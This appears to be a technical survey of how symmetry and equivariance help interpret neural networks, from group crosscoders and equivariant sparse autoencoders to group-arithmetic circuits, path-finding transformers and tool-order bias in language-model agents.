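Comparing the blocks within a feature shows that feature's symmetry. A line detector's blocks repeated after a half turn, while a curve detector's repeated only after a full turn. Olah and colleagues had earlier worked out these symmetries by inspecting neurons.

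When Gorton plotted the group crosscoder's features so that similar ones were close together, they formed clusters that largely matched the families found by hand. One cluster, of divots and corners, ran from angular shapes to curved ones. The features of an ordinary sparse autoencoder formed less distinct groups, but some of this difference may come from the measure of similarity and not from the features. The group crosscoder's plot used the best match over all shifts, whereas the autoencoder's used plain cosine similarity, which separates rotated copies from each other.

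A perfect match also doesn't show that the network detects the two features with matching circuits. In the example, the two lists contain the same four sets of activations in a different order, so they match after a shift whatever the activations are. The network could detect upward curves with three neurons and rightward ones with six unrelated neurons, and the similarity would still be 1. The test finds features that represent rotated versions of the same thing, which helps in listing families, but whether one member can serve as a template for the others depends on the weights.

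### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

A group crosscoder needs a block for every transformation, so its dictionary grows with the group. Erdogan and Lucic store each feature only once and learn separately what the transformations do to the activations. Their method assumes that

ψ(gx) = Σ_i z_i(x) ρ(g) D_i.

When the input changes from x to gx, the strengths z_i stay the same, and the same matrix ρ(g) changes every direction D_i. In the curve example, a quarter turn would leave the strength of "a curve is present" unchanged but change its direction from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0, 0).

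The method has two parts, which can be trained in either order. One is a sparse autoencoder that should give every version of an input the same code and rebuild the activations for a reference version from that code. Erdogan and Lucic tried three training objectives for this. The first trains the autoencoder to rebuild the reference activations from those of any version. The other two train it only to rebuild the reference activations from themselves, and add a penalty when the codes or the reconstructions differ between versions.

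The other part is a matrix M for a quarter turn and, for D4, a second matrix R for a reflection. Training minimizes

‖ψ(gᵖhᵠx) − MᵖRᵠψ(x)‖²,

where g is the quarter turn, h is the reflection, and p and q count how often each is applied. Two matrices are enough for all eight members of D4. Multiplying the rebuilt reference activations by MᵖRᵠ then gives the activations for any other version.

The matrices fitted well. The table shows how much of the variation in the transformed activations they explained under D4, compared with assuming that the activations don't change.

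| Images | Network | With M and R | Assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| shapes | small convolutional network | 97.3% | 20.0% |
| shapes | small fully connected network | 97.2% | 68.6% |
| shapes | vision transformer | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| galaxies | convolutional network | 95.1% | 92.1% |
| blood cells | vision transformer | 88.8% | 80.6% |

The first row is the most impressive. The transformer's activations for the shapes were already so similar across orientations that only 5% was left to explain, and the matrices accounted for about two thirds of that. For the galaxies, the matrices accounted for less than half of what was left to explain.

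### Worse reconstructions, more useful features

Erdogan and Lucic first tested whether their method finds the right features by using artificial data. They made activations with 16 numbers by adding up features they had chosen, and varied the number of features from 8 to 32. They compared their method with group crosscoders and with two kinds of conventional sparse autoencoder, each in a narrow version and one four times as wide. The equivariant autoencoders rebuilt the activations less accurately, but as the number of features increased, they found the true features more accurately than the others did. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that the other autoencoders learn directions that match no true feature but help to rebuild many different inputs.

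The images of shapes had one shape in each quarter, chosen from eight. Probes had to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about them from the autoencoders' reconstructions. These are the average F1 scores for D4, with eight active features in each code and the reconstructions limited to the 16 most relevant features:

| Question | Ordinary | Ordinary, four times as wide | Equivariant |
|---|---|---|---|
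| Is this shape present? | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.62 |

The largest gains are on the questions about orientation, but the comparison probably favors the equivariant method there. Its code omits the image's orientation, which the reconstruction restores through MᵖRᵠ, with the correct p and q supplied from outside. An ordinary autoencoder has to recover the orientation from the activations. On the question about position alone, the wide ordinary autoencoder did better.

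This problem doesn't arise with the images of galaxies (four kinds) and blood cells (18 types), because their labels don't depend on orientation and the probes used only the codes. The equivariant codes gave the most accurate probes on both sets, and on the galaxies these probes eventually matched ones trained on the network's own activations. Different training objectives did best on the two sets, so no objective is an obvious default.

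The equivariant autoencoders generally reconstructed activations worse than the conventional ones on the galaxies and cells, and for the transformer on shapes. For the two small networks on shapes, they tended to do better. So useful features don't always come with worse reconstruction, and reconstruction quality is a poor guide to which autoencoder has found them.

The features are also "useful" only in the sense that they help probes classify images. Nobody changed a feature and checked whether the network's behaviour changed as predicted. Orientation also matters to someone who wants to know where an agent is heading, whereas a galaxy classifier can ignore it.

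### How it could work on the Sokoban agent

No published work appears to use a group crosscoder or an equivariant sparse autoencoder on an agent, though researchers have used more conventional versions. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) found that some features had overfitted to particular sequences of moves and worked somewhat like look-up tables. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied an agent that puts shapes into buckets, and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) studied robots that follow written instructions.

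The following procedure for Sokoban is therefore an untested proposal. The network is a good place to try it because we can check the procedure's results against the known path channels.

First, the analyst replays each game on all eight versions of its level, relabelling the moves to match. The analyst must force these moves because the network isn't exactly equivariant and might otherwise choose different ones, and then the boards would no longer match.

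Next, the analyst matches each square on the original board to its position on the turned one. On a ten-by-ten grid, a clockwise quarter turn moves the square in row r and column c to row c and column 11 − r, so row 2, column 3 becomes row 3, column 9. But most of the network's channels mark a square at a position slightly displaced from it, and this displacement doesn't turn with the board. For the same square, the analyst reads a channel displaced one square upwards at row 1, column 3 on the original board and at row 2, column 9 on the turned one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* lists the displacements, which the researchers found by trying every shift of up to two squares and keeping the best fit.

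The three layers have 96 channels in all, so the encoder would receive 96 numbers for each square and the decoder would predict 8 × 96 = 768. Combining the layers makes sense because a channel's rotated counterpart may be in a different layer. The analyst could also train the code to predict the agent's next move, as in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, with the move relabelled for each version.

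Group theory predicts what the shifts should show. A feature for "a target is here" should have eight similar blocks. "The box will go up from here" should belong to a family of four, with each block appearing twice, because one reflection leaves "up" unchanged. "The route comes from below and turns right here" should belong to a family of eight. A blank block would suggest that the network doesn't represent the feature in that orientation.

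Finally, the analyst changes the strength of one feature from each family and checks whether the same change to the others has the matching effect. The analyst also compares the kernels, since different mechanisms can produce matching effects.

An easier first step may be to compare the features of an existing sparse autoencoder. Gorton tried this before developing group crosscoders, recording each feature's strength on every version of every image and looking for features whose records match after a shift. Gorton published no results and notes that the records become very long. But trained autoencoders for the Sokoban network are already public. In these, "agent up" should be active on the original board when "agent right" is active on the turned one.

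An equivariant sparse autoencoder would be harder to use because it needs a reference version of every input, and Sokoban levels, unlike the shapes, have no standard orientation. Activations that mean "this box will go right" may come from an original board or from a rotated board on which the box originally went up, and the encoder can't distinguish the two. When all versions are equally likely, the reconstruction with the smallest squared error is their average. With one channel for each direction, that average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which shows that the box will move but not in which direction.

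The analyst could avoid this by rotating every example so that the planned push points up. But that requires already knowing the push's direction, from a probe or a path channel, and the method was supposed to find such features by itself. A group crosscoder doesn't have this problem, because it can learn the four directions as separate features and match them afterwards.

### When the symmetry misleads

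Both methods require the analyst to choose the group in advance. Even *MIRROR* (2026), which learns from robot data how observations and actions change under a symmetry, starts from a known group. A wrong choice could hide what the analyst most needs to see. For example, if an analyst assumes D4 symmetry when studying the mouse that prefers the top right corner of its maze, training would push "heading for the top right" and "heading for the bottom left" towards the same code, although the network treats the two corners very differently.

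The group may also be right for the task even though the activations don't transform neatly under it. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) found that VoxMol, a network that generates molecules, rebuilds rotated molecules correctly even though its internal codes for them differ considerably. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) measured an average cosine similarity of 0.64 between codes for different rotations of the same molecule, hardly more than the 0.58 between codes for different molecules. The codes also didn't simply rotate with the molecule. A fitted matrix might still relate them, but an analyst should check that it does before training an autoencoder that depends on it.

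Ignoring the group can be just as misleading. Hansen, Calissano and Feragen (2024), in *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*, studied a network whose code for a molecule contains one number per atom, in whatever order the atoms are listed. If one listing gives the code (1, 5), the reverse listing gives (5, 1). The distance between these codes is about 5.7, while a different molecule with the code (2, 4) is only 1.4 away from the first. An analyst who clusters codes by distance would therefore pair two different molecules instead of two listings of the same one.

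Sorting the numbers solves this, because both listings become (1, 5). When Hansen and colleagues plotted codes for a large collection of small molecules, the unsorted codes showed no apparent relation to chemical properties, but the sorted codes showed a clear pattern. They found a similar improvement for images of rotated digits, using random combinations of activations that don't change when the image is rotated. An ordinary classifier trained on rotated digits had the same problem, so the problem isn't limited to architectures with built-in symmetry.

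On Sokoban, grouping raw activations could separate plans that are identical except for their direction. The analyst can compare each pair in its best-matching orientation instead, using the distance

d = min_g ‖z₁ − g z₂‖,

which is the same idea as Gorton's test. But this distance discards the direction, so the analyst should also record which g gave the best match. Without it, nobody could predict the agent's next move.

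Probes and interventions may also lead to different conclusions about what symmetry does inside a network. In an informal 2026 experiment with classifiers of gravitational lenses, probes could identify an image's orientation about equally well in a network with a D4-equivariant encoder and in one without. However, interventions on the same layer affected the ordinary network about 3.6 times as strongly. Symmetry may not explain this difference, because the ordinary network's error on a measure of training quality was also about 13 times as large, and the two probes received differently processed activations. Testing whether the symmetry was responsible would require comparing networks of similar quality using identical probes.

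## Does symmetry help on tasks that have no spatial layout?

Some symmetries don't depend on spatial layout. Adding 3 to one number in a sum raises the total by 3, and renaming every town in a road network doesn't change which roads form the shortest route. Researchers have analyzed the internals of small networks that do arithmetic and transformers that find paths.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition works like a clock. With modulus 7, the numbers run from 0 to 6 and then start again, so 5 + 4 = 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that small transformers trained on this task turn the numbers into angles.

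With modulus 7, each step is a seventh of a full turn, or 51.4 degrees. The number 5 becomes 257.1 degrees and 4 becomes 205.7. They add up to 462.9 degrees, a full turn plus 102.9, which is the angle for 2. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle and combines them with identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It also uses multiples k of the basic angle, called frequencies. Leaving aside how strongly it weights each frequency, its score, or logit, for a possible answer c is

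Σ_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

where a and b are the inputs and p is the modulus. The correct answer makes every cosine equal to 1. These are the scores for 5 + 4 with modulus 7:

| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 1 and 2 | k = 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to put the correct answer first, but extra frequencies increase its lead from 0.38 to 3.50. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier researchers found three to eight frequencies in transformers, while simpler networks used every frequency.

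The score depends only on a + b − c. Adding s to a and t to b moves the score that c had to c + s + t. This is equivariance, with shifts of the inputs in place of rotations of a board. Inside the network, adding 1 to an input rotates each cosine-sine pair by a fixed angle. Nanda and colleagues used modulus 113, which gives 113³ scores, about 1.4 million, but at most 113 different values.

However, the symmetry doesn't show that the network uses angles, because a memorised table that scores the correct sum 1 and every other answer 0 is equally equivariant. Researchers had to find the angles in the weights and activations. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) has since found the same trigonometric method in a network that adds numbers represented by images.

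### Matrices or cosets?

Modular addition is one example of combining two members of a group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on several other groups. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and is trained to output the one that results from doing both in succession.

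Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation that replaces angles with matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each member of the group so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the members. An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller ones. In their explanation, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of the matrix for abc⁻¹. The trace is largest when abc⁻¹ is the member that changes nothing, which is the case when c is the correct answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the circle is a special case.

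In their main S5 network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. Removing the rest left the network's loss unchanged.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same architecture and task but reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, except in the trivial case where each matrix is 1 or −1. The signals entering almost every neuron take only a few values, one for each coset of some subgroup. A typical coset is the set of all rearrangements that move the object in place 1 to place 5. They argue that the network works out which cosets the answer belongs to, and that the scores match the traces as a side effect.

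They supported this with interventions. For example, if the neurons only need to distinguish zero from other values, replacing ReLU with the absolute value should not hurt performance. The replacement reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues later repeated the interventions on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, and found qualitatively similar results (*Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, 2025). Passing these tests was therefore weak evidence for the coset explanation.

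### A grid of copied neurons

Wu and colleagues found that both earlier teams had described real properties of the same neurons. Their formula is easier to follow with three objects than with five.

Rearrangement y moves the objects first and x moves them second, so each object goes from a starting place to a middle place and then to a final place. The three middle places have the labels −1, 0 and 1. The network has one neuron for each pair of a starting place j and a final place i. The neuron takes the label of the middle place that x sends to i, subtracts the label of the middle place that y sends j to, and applies ReLU.

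If the object from j ends up at i, the two middle places are the same and the neuron outputs zero. Any positive output therefore means that the object does not go from j to i. The output layer subtracts this output from the score of every rearrangement that would move an object from j to i.

For example, let y swap places 1 and 2, and let x move 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. With the labels −1, 0 and 1 for middle places 1, 2 and 3, the nine neurons have these outputs:

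| | from 1 | from 2 | from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The correct answer moves 1 to 3, leaves 2 in place and moves 3 to 1. Its three penalties are all 0. Leaving everything in place gives a total penalty of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1, and the other four rearrangements have totals of 1, 2, 2 and 2.

This works for any x and y. For each possible answer, the three differences before ReLU add up to zero, because the same three labels appear on both sides of the subtractions. So either all three are zero, which happens only for the correct answer, or at least one is positive and the answer is penalised.

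Renaming the final places reorders the rows of the table, and renaming the starting places reorders the columns. Any neuron can take the place of any other in this way, so all nine are copies of one template. With five objects there are 25 copies, though trained networks often split one copy's job among several neurons. In symbols, if g renames the final places and h the starting places, the score f obeys

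f(gzh | gx, yh) = f(z | x, y),

where z is the possible answer. The network is equivariant in each input separately, though only approximately in practice.

The template also explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues. Two representations of S5 both use four-by-four matrices, but networks learn one much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues showed that the common one needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100.

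*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since explained part of this structure. It proves that, for any finite group, training drives each neuron towards a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, where that differs). The proof covers networks whose neurons square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, trained on every pair of group elements. An analyst can therefore list the possible kinds of neuron in such a network before looking at its weights.

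### Compact proofs

Because the interventions had been inconclusive, Wu and colleagues used a stricter test. A compact proof uses an explanation to guarantee a network's accuracy with less computation than trying every input. Their program has four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out the idealised network's margin, which is how far the correct answer's score is ahead of the next best.
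3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

For instance, if the correct answer leads by 5 points and the differences can close the gap by at most 3, the real network must still rank it first. A wrong explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the idealised network would then be far from the real one and the limit in step 3 would be large.

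Symmetry saves time in step 2. The idealised network is exactly equivariant in both inputs, so its margin is the same for all 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of rearrangements, and the program has to run it only once. Step 3 still takes time, so the whole proof is only about three times faster than trying every pair, taking 0.75 seconds on average instead of 2.20. In theory the speedup grows with the size of the group, because the running time for a group of n members grows with n² instead of n³.

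Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S5. In 55 of them, the neurons fitted the explanation on inspection. The average accuracy guarantee for these networks was 91.7%, and 45 of them had a guarantee of at least 95%. In the other 45 networks, some of the 25 pairs had no neuron, or the labels of the middle places differed between neurons, and the guarantee was essentially zero. The average across all 100 networks was therefore 50.4%.

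The earlier explanations gave much weaker guarantees. The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network, because it leaves open many of the values that the neurons and output weights could take, and the program has to use the worst case. The matrix explanation leaves out how ReLU neurons multiply matrices, and Wu and colleagues got no useful guarantee from it either. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, and they acknowledge that their translation of the coset explanation may have been too pessimistic.

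All 100 networks were about 100% accurate. A network that always combines group members correctly is automatically equivariant in the answers it chooses, so all 100 behaved symmetrically. But only 55 had the symmetric mechanism that Wu and colleagues described.

### When symbols have no fixed meaning

In these networks, each input symbol always stands for the same member of the group, so the network can give it a permanent angle or matrix. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025, *In-Context Algebra*) prevented this by giving a four-layer transformer long lists of facts such as "kb = i" and reassigning the symbols at random in every list. The transformer had to infer each symbol's meaning from the other facts in the list.

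Renaming the symbols is now a symmetry of the task, and 16 symbols can be renamed in 16! (about 21 trillion) ways. The transformer learned rules that don't depend on the symbols' names, rather than the angles found earlier. One attention head copies the answer if the same fact has already appeared, with its two inputs in either order. Other mechanisms recognise the symbol that leaves everything unchanged, or rule out answers that earlier facts have already used.

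The symmetry explains why fixed angles wouldn't help here, but it doesn't determine which of the many possible name-independent rules a network will learn. The transformer was nearly perfect on problems it could solve with these mechanisms, but scored only about 60% on problems that required chaining several facts together. Swapping the inputs isn't valid in every group, yet the copying head promotes the symbol it attends to more than 97% of the time, including when that symbol is wrong.

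### Climbing a tree

Path-finding is closer to planning. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer on binary trees with 16 numbered nodes. The input lists the tree's edges in shuffled order, then the goal and the root, and the transformer must output the path from the root to the goal. It was correct on 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

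At a fork near the root, nothing about the two branches shows which one leads to the goal. It is easier to start at the goal, because every node has only one parent. The transformer does this in a procedure called backward chaining. Suppose the path is 7 → 3 → 9 → 12:

1. The first layer combines the two ends of each edge, so that the position for "12" in the edge 9 → 12 also contains "9". It also copies the goal, 12, to the last position of the input.
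2. The second layer looks for the edge that leads to 12 and copies its source, 9, to the last position.
3. The third layer finds the edge that leads to 9 and copies 3.
4. The fourth layer finds the edge that leads to 3 and copies 7, the current node. The node before it in the chain, 3, is the next step.

With six layers, the transformer can climb at most five edges this way. For longer paths, it climbs from several nodes at once, stores the partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them where they overlap. If that isn't enough, it favours children of the current node that have children of their own, since the others are dead ends.

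Brinkmann and colleagues tested the chain by replacing the output of one layer's attention head with the same head's output for a different tree. The two trees had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the head passes on only that node, the swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five edges, the transformer kept close to 100% of its performance.

Renumbering the nodes throughout the input renumbers them in the correct path and changes nothing else. There are 21 trillion ways to do this, the same as for the 16 symbols, so the size of the group is not a practical limit here, whereas it limits D4 to a factor of eight.

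The main analysis didn't use this symmetry. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the mechanism with placeholders such as A and B, so their explanation treats all names alike, but they didn't measure whether the network does. The swaps could have changed the names but kept them fixed. A direct test would be to rename the nodes and check whether the last position then contains the new name at every layer.

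The order in which the input lists the edges doesn't affect the correct path either, but the network is less symmetric under this reordering. The analysis covers only lists that start at the bottom of the tree and work up. With other orders, the network seemed to use similar mechanisms but stored its partial paths at different positions.

### Two studies that do use renaming

In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in networks of up to ten nodes, where loops are allowed. They made 100 versions of each input by renaming the nodes and shuffling the list of edges, then averaged the distances between the activations for different edges across these versions. Averaging matters because these transformers process the list from left to right, so the activations for one edge can't reflect edges that appear later.

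The averages showed that edges close together in the network of nodes are also close together in the transformer's activation space. These distances closely matched those from spectral decomposition, a standard method, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for most of the models. At each step, the transformer seems to choose the edge at the current node that is nearest in activation space to an edge at the target. Cohen and colleagues wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, which found the shortest path in 99.32% of test cases, compared with 99.42% for the transformer. However, the averaged distances don't describe any single run exactly, and similar accuracy doesn't prove that the transformer uses the same procedure.

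In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) used renaming to simplify the weights themselves. Their two-layer transformer performs depth-first search, which follows a route to a dead end and then backs up to try another branch. Its trainable weights form four matrices, each with one weight for every pair of nodes. Renaming can turn any pair of different nodes into any other such pair, and any node paired with itself into any other node paired with itself. If the weights respect this symmetry, each matrix therefore contains only two different numbers, one for each kind of pair. With 16 nodes, this reduces 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 weights to 8.

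Ma and Sojoudi proved that training preserves this form if the weights start in it and every update averages over all possible renamings. In an experiment with only 128 random renamings per update, two of the matrices moved far from the symmetric form early in training and later returned almost exactly to it, so an analyst who looked too early would have missed the symmetry.

To explain the search, an analyst who has the eight numbers also needs to know what the network's two attention heads do. Suppose the search has gone from node 5 to node 1, then to node 2, and back to node 1, which also leads to node 3. The forward head gives points to the nodes that 1 leads to (2 and 3) and cancels the points for nodes already visited, which leaves 3. The backtracking head adds points for the nodes from which the search arrived at 1 (5 and 2) and subtracts points for the nodes it went to from 1 (2),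 which leaves 5. The forward head's points are worth more, so the search continues to 3. Once it has visited 3 and returned to 1, only 5 has any points, so the search backs up to 5.

Ma and Sojoudi designed these heads by hand and trained only part of the network, so they knew from the start what to look for.

### Why arithmetic was the easier case

In group arithmetic, every problem is a transformed version of every other. Shifting the two inputs can turn 0 + 0 into any other sum, and all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements in S5 form a single orbit. If an exactly equivariant network solves one problem, it solves them all, so the compact proof needs only one run of the idealised network.

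Renaming a tree's nodes can't change its shape, and there are 24,631 differently shaped trees with 16 nodes and at most two children per node. A network that is perfectly symmetric under renaming could therefore find the path in one shape and fail in another. In arithmetic, the symmetry comes from the operation the network has to compute, whereas symmetry under renaming only shows that the labels don't matter.

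A researcher who knows only that a network respects renaming of the nodes also can't tell which algorithm it uses. Brinkmann and colleagues' transformer climbs from the goal, Cohen and colleagues' seems to compare distances, and Ma and Sojoudi's explores and backtracks. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) adds a fourth method, in which a one-layer transformer writes out the path from the goal to the root and then reverses it. All four methods work equally well whatever the nodes are called.

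## How far does this carry to agents that act through language and tools?

A language-model agent reads and writes text. Its prompt usually contains a task, a list of tools or possible actions, and a record of what has happened so far. It replies with an action, such as a call to a weather service or a click on a web page. There is no board to rotate, so an analyst who wants templates has to find other changes that leave the task essentially the same.

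### What could replace rotations

Renaming is the closest match. If we rename a file everywhere in the prompt, only the file's name should change in the correct command, so the agent should be equivariant to renaming. Renamings form a group, as node renamings did in the path-finding transformers.

Reorderings of a list of options also form a group. An agent's answer should be invariant to the order if it names the chosen tool, but equivariant if it gives a position such as "option 2", because the number must change to match the tool's new position.

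Paraphrasing is harder to treat as a symmetry. "Book me a flight" and "I need a plane ticket" may ask for the same thing, but no rule that turns one into the other also works on other sentences. An analyst can still check whether a paraphrase changes the model's answer, but can't derive one case from another the way they can with a rotated board.

Five interchangeable tools can appear in 5! = 120 orders, whereas D4 has eight transformations. If an agent respects this symmetry, its behaviour with one order determines its behaviour with the other 119.

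The saving inside the network is smaller. Suppose the five listings are identical, and we record how strongly an attention head connects each position in the list to every position, including itself. That gives 25 numbers. If the head is symmetric, these numbers take only two values, one for a position's connection to itself and one for its connection to any other position, as in Ma and Sojoudi's weight matrices. Symmetry therefore reduces 25 numbers to two, a factor of 12.5, even though the group has 120 members.

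Reordering symmetry doesn't reduce the number of weights, because a transformer already uses the same weights at every position in the text, as a convolutional network does at every square. Egressy and Stühmer (2025), in *Set-LLM*, point out that attention by itself ignores order, and that designers add order through position numbers and restrictions on which words can attend to which. The symmetry can simplify only the analysis of activations, and only if the model has that symmetry.

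### Does the order of the tools matter?

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested this on seven language models. They assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather, with 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. Their measure of position bias is

½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/5|,

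where Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to position i. It is 0 if the model chooses all positions equally often and 0.8 if it always chooses the first. They measured bias towards particular tools in the same way.

| Model | Position bias | Tool bias |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.168 | 0.330 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.306 | 0.365 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.336 | 0.320 |
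| ToolLLaMA | 0.391 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.423 | 0.331 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.504 | 0.249 |

A model would score 0.504 if it chose one position about 70% of the time and divided the rest equally. Even Qwen3's score corresponds to choosing one position 37% of the time instead of 20%.

The two columns measure violations of different symmetries. Position bias violates invariance to the order of the tools, and tool bias violates invariance to exchanging one tool for an equivalent one. A model that always chose the same tool, wherever it appeared, would have no position bias and the largest possible tool bias. A low position bias may therefore only mean that the model strongly favours one tool. Consistent with this, Blankenstein and colleagues found that models relied more on position when no tool clearly dominated.

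Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, reduced the choice to two tools and showed every pair in both orders. When the listings were identical, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini both chose the first tool about 86% of the time and the second about 14%. In earlier, exploratory trials with two neutral listings, DeepSeek-V3 and three OpenAI models also favored the first tool, choosing it 80% to 97% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 favored the second, choosing the first only 21% of the time.

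A preference between identical listings does no harm. It is a way of breaking a tie, like the Sokoban network's slight preference for "down". What matters more is whether order still has an effect when the tools differ, and here the results for GPT-5.4-nano depend on the difference:

| The two tools | Advantage of the first place, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| identical listings | +72 |
| equivalent listings, no praise | +47 |
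| one tool lacks the region or language that the task needs | 0 |
| one tool's numeric limit is too small, but its listing praises it | −71 |

In the third row, the model always chose the suitable tool, whatever the order. An analyst who studied one order could safely assume that the model would make the same choice in the others, though not necessarily by the same mechanism. In the last row, order largely determined whether the agent chose a suitable tool. When Wang presented the limits as separate fields without sales text, the gap shrank from 71 points to 20.

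Blankenstein and colleagues found less bias in larger models, and neither study tested the frontier models of late 2026. Order may therefore matter less to those models, but an analyst would have to measure its effect for the model and the kind of choice in question.

### Changing names and wording

Blankenstein and colleagues also replaced the tools' names with random 20-character strings. A model that treated names as arbitrary labels would have made the same choices, but the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5-turbo shifted, by amounts that varied widely between groups of tools. Scrambling the tool and parameter descriptions had a larger effect on both models and moved about 45% of Gemini's choices to a different tool.

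In Wang's experiments, combining four kinds of uncheckable praise, such as "world-class", in a tool's listing raised its share of choices by 43 or 44 points. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool with too small a numeric limit in 16% of trials without such praise and 51% with it. Adding praise isn't strictly paraphrasing, but it doesn't change what the tool can do.

Changing the wording can affect an agent's internal representation as well as its choice, as it did when the Qwen model read the same maze in different text formats.

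### Making a language model ignore order

Designers can impose invariance to order, as they can impose D4 symmetry on a board. An ordinary language model numbers the words or word fragments in its prompt and lets each attend only to itself and earlier ones. This attention rule reveals the order even without the numbers, so Egressy and Stühmer changed both the numbering and the rule.

Suppose a question occupies positions 0 to 5 and a set of options follows. In Set-LLM, every option starts at position 6, wherever it appears in the list. Words in one option also can't attend to words in another. Without this second change, the model couldn't distinguish the options "Anna likes Paris" and "Ben likes London" from "Anna likes London" and "Ben likes Paris", because both pairs contain the same words at the same positions. With attention between options blocked, "Paris" can attend to "Anna" only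 when both are in the same option.

Egressy and Stühmer prove that the output is then the same for every order of the options. They adapted five models with one to eight billion parameters and fine-tuned them on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They report that the adapted models were at least as accurate as the original models given randomly ordered options. Running an ordinary model on every order and taking a vote would instead require 120 runs for five options.

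This architecture would also help interpretability researchers. An option's activations don't depend on its place in the list, so an explanation of how the model processes an option in one place holds exactly for the others. The model also has to compare options through the text they share, such as the question or the reply, which narrows down where to look for the comparison. But multiple-choice questions are much simpler than an agent's task, and somebody has to mark which parts of the prompt are unordered.

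Two simpler methods don't change the network. A program could sort the tools alphabetically before the model sees them, which is the standard-orientation method applied to a list. Blankenstein and colleagues instead had a small model, Qwen3-14B, pick out the suitable tools, and a program then chose one of them at random. The small model's selections were correct 99.6% of the time, and it found 88.6% of the suitable tools. Both methods can make the whole system's choices more even, but neither makes the language model easier to explain.

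### Why months form a circle

Language models do learn some symmetric representations without any special architecture. Their activations for the twelve months, for example, lie roughly on a circle. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace this circle to how often words occur near each other. They measure this with

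Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ),

where Pᵢ is how often word i occurs and Pᵢⱼ is how often words i and j occur close together. M is positive for pairs that occur together more often than chance would predict.

Their theory covers word embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word from these statistics alone. If the lists are long enough, the inner product of two words' lists (the sum of the products of matching numbers) comes close to M.

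A made-up example with the four seasons shows where the circle comes from. Suppose M is 2 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. Subtracting the average, which is 1, leaves 1, 0 and −1. The points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) have exactly these inner products, and they lie a quarter turn apart on a circle. The argument works whenever M depends only on the interval between two seasons. With twelve months, there are also circles that the months go round two or more times a year.

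The symmetry is approximate in real text. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) found that the interval between two months explained 87% of the variation in M for a 17-million-word sample of Wikipedia. On the first circle, neighbouring months were typically 31 degrees apart, close to the ideal 30.

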